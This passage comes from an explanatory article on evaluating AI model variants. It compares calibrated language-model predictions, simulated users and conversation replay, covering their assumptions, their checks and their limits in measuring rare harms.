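(average of μ over simulated users of B) − (average of μ over simulated users of A).

This works under two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the variant adds no information about the human outcome once we know a person's traits and the simulated response. Comparability means that simulated and human responses are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the calibration data, and that the experiment and the calibration data cover the same range.

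Persson and colleagues tried this on old experiments by the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. They chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the predictions.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
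|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% |
| Language model, raw | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

Persson and colleagues conclude that the two flexible methods at the bottom close the gap, because the remaining difference is within sampling error. But both estimates are only about two-thirds of the human effect, and a gap too small to detect in 417 tests may remain.

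Random variation in a single answer shrinks the estimated effect, and averaging several answers reduces this shrinkage. In the simple linear case, if the noise in one answer has the same variance as the signal, the estimate is half of the true effect with one answer and 91% of it with an average of ten.

Teams can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated predictions are right on average in each group. The linear calibration failed this check and the flexible methods passed. Passing doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for a new kind of change. In a simulation, Persson and colleagues calibrated on old treatments and then introduced one that affected the outcome partly in a way the language model's responses didn't capture. The estimate missed the true effect of 0.72 by 0.14. They also derived a bound on the error when the new data differ from the calibration data.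 When they compared earlier Upworthy tests with later ones, the bound was 3.30, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible error for a click rate.

Simulating a conversation is harder than predicting clicks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that simulated users made tasks easier for AI agents and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulators also represented some groups, including speakers of Indian English, worse than others.

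Realistic responses from simulated users don't guarantee accurate estimates of treatment effects either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) reports that language models matched simpler statistical methods on realism but made errors about twice as large when estimating effects. Randomly assigning simulated users to treatments may not even remove confounding. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such experiments are effectively observational studies, because changing the treatment can also change the kind of person the language model portrays.

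### Which method for which outcome

| | Replay with a small experiment | Task mix within one version | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | replay matches live replies, and users' hidden states don't shape them | task mix has no hidden link to the outcome | simulated responses capture the whole effect on people |
| Possible check | replay a model on its own conversations | shuffle quality scores among users, which should remove the effect | compare with past human experiments |
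| What the check can't show | whether longer conversations would unfold the same way | whether programmers and novelists differ in other ways | whether a new kind of change will behave like the old ones |
| Engagement or quality | good for single replies | plausible with rich data on users | useful for screening ideas |
| Rare harms | good for counting bad replies, poor for what follows | poor | poor |

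Replay with a small experiment is the most trustworthy of these methods, because users are still assigned to variants at random and the team can test many of its other assumptions. Tribbia's method is worth trying when no experiment is possible, but a team should treat its result as an adjusted correlation. Simulated users are most useful for deciding which variants to test on people. Persson and colleagues recommend a pilot with human users, which should be larger the more harm a wrong launch would do and the more novel the change is.

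None of the three removes the need for large samples to measure rare harms among users. Suppose A gives a dangerous reply 100 times in a million and B 150 times. Replaying each variant on a million stored contexts would show a difference of about three standard errors. An experiment with 20,000 replies per variant would produce only about two dangerous replies from A and three from B, too few to estimate how often such a reply leads to harm. The team would know that B gives more dangerous replies, but would have to assume that they are as harmful, on average, as those from A.

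Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million, though it would happen regularly in a product with hundreds of millions of users. To find such failures before launch, the team has to search for them with hard test conversations and people trying to break the model.
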